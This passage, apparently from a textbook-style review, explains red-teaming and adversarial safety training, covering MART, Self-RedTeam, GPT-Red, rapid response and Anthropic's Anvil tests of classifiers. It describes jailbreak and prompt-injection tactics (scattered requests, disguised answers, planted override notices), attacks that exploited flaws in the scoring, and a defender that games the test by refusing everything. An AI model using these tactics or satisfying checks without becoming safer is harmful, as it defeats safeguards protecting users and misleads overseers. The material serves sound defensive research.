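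*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that attackers could get past the earlier design by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read without the prompt. The new classifier therefore reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

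A better defence doesn't always mean more over-refusal. The final system flagged only 0.05% of traffic, while the earlier rate of extra refusals was 0.38%.

Even so, experts outside the bounty used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version. Anthropic's automated attacker, Anvil, has since found severe jailbreaks in later classifiers. Training from rules can therefore cover many new tactics and still fail against a new search for jailbreaks.

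### Training methods found by automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for better training methods. For each of ten problems, including jailbreaks, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. For jailbreaks, the agents used each method to train the small model Phi-4-mini for about half an hour. They could see their scores but not the test prompts, and a monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data.

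The jailbreak benchmarks used three kinds of attack: an added string of text, a role-play character and a rewording of the request. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved,

c = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before),

and combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore had to find methods that worked against all three attacks.

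The best jailbreak method scored 67% on this measure, but the figure is probably somewhat too high because the method was selected as the best of about 150 attempts. It also beat the untrained model on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the improvement carried over to a larger model. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so variety in the attacks that guide training seems to matter, as Mazeika and colleagues had suggested.

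A new benchmark may contain familiar tactics, so it doesn't necessarily test new ones. The agents also had to preserve the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but these checks wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless prompts that look like attacks.

Anthropic found a related problem when it trained models not to act against their users' interests. Training on dilemmas similar to those in a test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. Such training is risky because it makes the test less useful for detecting this behavior without necessarily fixing it.

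To measure how well safety training handles new tactics, a developer must keep some known tactics out of the training data, but releasing a model without that training would leave known weaknesses open. One solution is to train a test copy with a few tactics held out, measure how well it resists them, and then train the release version on all the known tactics. The result is measured only on the test copy, but it estimates how well the same training method will handle tactics that no one has found yet.

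## Retraining on discovered attacks and testing again

A developer who plans to release a model usually trains it on every successful attack the search found, then attacks it again to measure how much harder it has become to break. For this second round, the developer can replay the stored attacks or run a new search. Replaying takes less compute, but it can make a small improvement look like a complete fix.

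Suppose a search against the colour model stores 200 prompts that each succeeded once. The developer trains on them, replays them, and finds that four still work. Comparing this 2% success rate with the original 100% would overstate the improvement, because the tester kept only prompts that had succeeded. Some of them succeeded by chance, and perhaps only 140 would have succeeded again on the old model. The developer should therefore replay the prompts on both the old and retrained models, which in this case would show a fall from 70% to 2%.

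Even the corrected figure overstates how well the retrained model resists attacks, because the search fitted its prompts to the old model, and almost any change to a model can break a closely fitted prompt. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against nine models and tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, although nobody had trained the other models to resist them. In a new search, the attacker fits its prompts to the retrained model, as a real attacker would.

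*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

### MART's four rounds

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MART*, a study from Meta, repeated the cycle several times. The attacker and the target both started as copies of the same 65-billion-parameter Llama model, which had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. People wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts and labelled each with a type of harm and a style of attack. About 1,700 of these were for training. Each round had five steps:

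1. The attacker read prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The target answered the new prompts.
3. Two reward models scored each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. The attacker trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers.
5. The target trained on those of its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

The helpfulness score kept blunt refusals out of the training data. In one example, the target's refusal to write an insulting message scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the program left it out.

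After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers was up to 84.7% lower than for the model trained only to follow instructions. This is a relative reduction, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 3%. Helpfulness was 3% to 4% lower than after the first round.

These results come from fixed sets of prompts, 752 from the researchers' own collection and 2,312 from Anthropic's. The researchers' set used the same types of harm and styles of attack as the training data, so it mostly tested the model on new requests that used familiar tactics. The safety reward model that selected the training answers also scored the final test, although people checked the main results.

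MART ran a new attack in every round, but by the last round, training on the new prompts barely improved the target's safety. Either the target had become hard to break or the attacker had stopped producing new kinds of attacks. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because the attacker had learned to write prompts with the same type of harm and style as the examples it was shown.

### Responding to attacks after release

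When a jailbreak starts to spread among users, the developer may not have time for several rounds of training. In rapid response, a language model writes many variants of the few examples the developer has seen, and the developer trains a classifier to block the whole group. If users had shared three crossword clues that made the colour model name a colour, the variants might include hundreds of clues about other objects. The classifier could then block clues that nobody has tried yet, but it probably wouldn't block a jailbreak written as a translation exercise.

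Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes such a plan for the classifiers that protect its models against misuse for weapons. Anthropic can often fix a weakness within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but an attack that exposes a more basic flaw may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months. The response depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how many questions it works on, how good the answers are, and how much a fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

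Anthropic also has to notice the jailbreak. Slower and more accurate classifiers check conversations afterwards, a bounty programme pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and outside companies watch public forums and black markets.

Rapid response helps most when a new jailbreak takes longer to find than to block. In a public test of earlier classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions, but only four got past them on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. At that rate, someone working full time could find a replacement for a blocked jailbreak in little more than a week, about as long as a quick fix might take. Anvil has since found severe jailbreaks in a day or two. If outsiders built a similar system, they could find new jailbreaks faster than a developer could block them.

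Developers therefore also try to find the attacks first. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in its web-browsing agent, so that the company could fix them before anyone exploited them.

### Training attacker and defender together

In MART, the two models train in rounds, each on a batch of results from the other. Self-play updates both sides continuously. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduces Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites the requests it is given, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten requests.

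A judge decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains a point for a harmless reply and loses one for a harmful reply. It gains another point if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and loses a point otherwise. The attacker gets the opposite score, so the game is zero-sum. The table applies these rules to the colour model.

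| Request behind the prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of a ripe banana | Refuses | 2 | −2 |
| The colour of a ripe banana | Describes the smell | 0 | 0 |
| The colour of a ripe banana | Names the colour | −2 | 2 |
| The price of a tin of paint | Gives the price | 2 | −2 |
| The price of a tin of paint | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also prove a theorem about a simpler version of the game, in which a plain refusal always scores zero. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender's average score must then be at least zero, because otherwise it could do better by refusing everything. The attacker must already be using the prompts that give the defender its lowest score. If r is the defender's score and π_D is its strategy at equilibrium, it follows that

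r(p, π_D(p)) ≥ 0 for every prompt p.

Every reply is therefore safe, at least according to the judge. But a defender that refuses everything also meets this condition. And real training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. An attacker that never generates attacks based on crossword clues, for example, can stop improving while the defender is still vulnerable to them. The method separately rewards the attacker for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, so in practice the game isn't exactly zero-sum.

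In experiments, self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker settled on a few patterns late in training. Self-play also improved robustness on WildJailbreak by 65.5% compared with training a defender on fixed attacks. When the attacker and defender could each plan in notes hidden from the other, the attacks became 45.3% more varied and the defender refused fewer harmless prompts.

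This is good evidence that training against a changing opponent works better than training against a fixed one. However, WildJailbreak is a stored set of prompts, so the 65.5% doesn't measure how well the model would resist a new search for jailbreaks.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies self-play on a much larger scale. It mainly attacks through prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user sends instructions meant to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. If the colour model worked as a shop assistant, a customer might send it a fake notice that the rule about colours had been lifted, or a supplier might hide the notice in a paint catalogue.

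Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for one of its main products. They call it the largest safety training run ever published. The training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a task, a defender model and a goal for the attack, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. It sees feedback from judge models, sometimes everything the defender did, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens.
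3. GPT-Red submits its final attack. It earns nothing if the attack changes something that a real attacker couldn't control.
4. The program places the attack in the defender's task and lets the defender continue.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its original task.
6. Both models update their parameters.

Because the defender has to finish its task, it can't earn the full reward by stopping whenever something looks suspicious.

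Smaller experiments tested parts of this design. Defenders trained by self-play became robust faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against fixed attackers, even when those attackers could practise on the defender. Later versions of the attacker were also better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender, so the attacker had learned more than the weaknesses of its latest opponent.

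When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and was more prone to mode collapse. Mode collapse was also common in early self-play runs with a single defender. Training against many defenders with different strengths reduced the problem, because no single attack worked on all of them. Varied targets can therefore partly replace the diversity rewards used in other methods.

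Wallace and colleagues also compared two ways for an untrained attacker to use the same number of queries. Revising one attack in response to the defender's replies succeeded more often than making independent attempts, especially with many queries. PAIR's attacker, by contrast, had most of its successes in the first two queries. This difference may arise because a more capable attacker makes better use of feedback.

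Some of the attacks exploited flaws in the scoring. In one test, the rules banned Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and an automatic check counted the reply as a violation. Training a defender on such cases would teach it to satisfy the check without making it safer.

### GPT-Red against humans and GPT-5.6

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated a public competition on indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%.

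Part of this advantage comes from practising on the target. Without practice, an ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans. It did much better once it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still with the same access. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 got stuck on the harder ones. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

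OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers ranked a set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each subject area, along with every task in which an agent writes software. The table shows the main results.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and software tasks | Resisted more than 50% in every group and up to 89% |
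| Replayed human attacks from the competition | Resisted all of them |
| New GPT-Red search in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| A class of direct injections found by an early GPT-Red | Under 10% succeeded, compared with over 95% on GPT-5.1 |

The second and third rows use similar scenarios and show why the cycle has to end with a new search. OpenAI would have concluded from the replayed human attacks alone that GPT-5.6 was completely robust in this setting, but GPT-Red still found attacks that worked.

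If attempts were independent, even a 4% success rate would give about an 87% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, and a 0.05% rate about a 39% chance in 1,000. However, the competition test left out the other protections around OpenAI's products, so attackers would probably do worse in practice.

The more serious limitation is that GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and most of the test attacks. GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, so another attacker could succeed much more often. The human attacks came from a different source, but people had written them for older models and couldn't revise them. A new search by an attacker unrelated to GPT-Red would provide much stronger evidence.

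The headline figures also provide little information about jailbreak templates. GPT-Red did train on some jailbreaks, and was rewarded for eliciting replies close to the most harmful possible answer. The program rejected attacks that already contained the harmful content, such as requests to translate it, and attacks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation. But Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on other attacks. The results are therefore good evidence that the cycle can work on a very large scale, but only weak evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist a new jailbreak tactic.

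OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities, and that the model's robustness doesn't come from refusing legitimate requests.

### Replayed attacks, new attacks and real users

Anthropic used three methods to test the same safeguards, which are classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic replayed stored attacks, let Anvil adapt its attacks to the safeguards, and measured how often attempts succeeded in real API traffic. The tests used problems in mathematics, science and programming, and Anthropic counted a leak only if it revealed enough of the reasoning.

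| Measure | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The second and third rows give the number of requests Anvil sent before half of its test sessions had produced a substantial leak.

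In replay, the later classifiers missed about one-eightieth as many attacks as before. Anvil could still get past them, but it needed 3.4 times as many requests for Opus 5.5 and three times as many for Fable 5.1. That is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the replay figures suggest, especially against an attacker who can spread the requests over many accounts.

The adaptive test started from a library of 79 sessions that Anthropic had built, each of which paired a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using the library reduced the time for a test from about a day to three hours, and the test still ranked the versions of the safeguards in the same order. This suits a developer who wants to compare many versions quickly. However, Anthropic already knew these strategies when it improved the classifiers, so an attacker with an unfamiliar strategy might need fewer requests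 than the table shows.

In a separate cybersecurity test, Anthropic compared its models with safeguards on and off. Most tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages without safeguards and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them, and the largest increase was 28-fold. Anvil still completed the great majority of tasks on Opus 5 with safeguards on, so the success rate alone would not have shown most of the safeguards' effect, which was to increase the number of messages an attack needed.

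Real traffic is the closest of the three measures to what the developer cares about, but it is the hardest to interpret. The people who try to extract reasoning may change from month to month, and some may give up or move to another model when the safeguards improve. A rate of 0% could mean that few skilled attackers tried. Anthropic changed other protections during the same period, so it doesn't attribute the whole decline to its work with Anvil. All three measures improved together, which is some evidence that the tests track real attacks, but it doesn't show how much of the decline seen in real traffic came from the new classifiers.

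### Keeping the final test independent

AI agents can now run much of this cycle themselves, which makes it easier to train for the test by accident. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore safety to a version of Gemma 4 12B that no longer refused requests. The agent wrote its own training examples and could check its progress on 338 questions any number of times. Another 337 stayed hidden until it chose its final version.

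Testing on the hidden questions helps detect a model that has only learned to handle the first set. But both sets came from the same two benchmarks, so this is a test of new requests, the easiest of the four tests of generalisation. A developer who retrains on discovered attacks should hold back an attacker as well as some questions. One attacker can supply the training data, and another, as different from the first as possible, can run the final search. Once the developer trains on the second attacker's successes, the next test needs a new attacker.

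The developer should run the final search on both the old and the new model, with the same attacker and query budget. Comparing results from different years is likely to understate the benefit of retraining, because attackers improve with the models they run on. Anthropic found, for example, that Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger version of Claude. Suppose last year's attacker broke the old colour model on 60% of questions, and this year's attacker breaks the new one on 60% and the old one on 90%. The new model is clearly harder to break, though the two 60% results alone would show no improvement.
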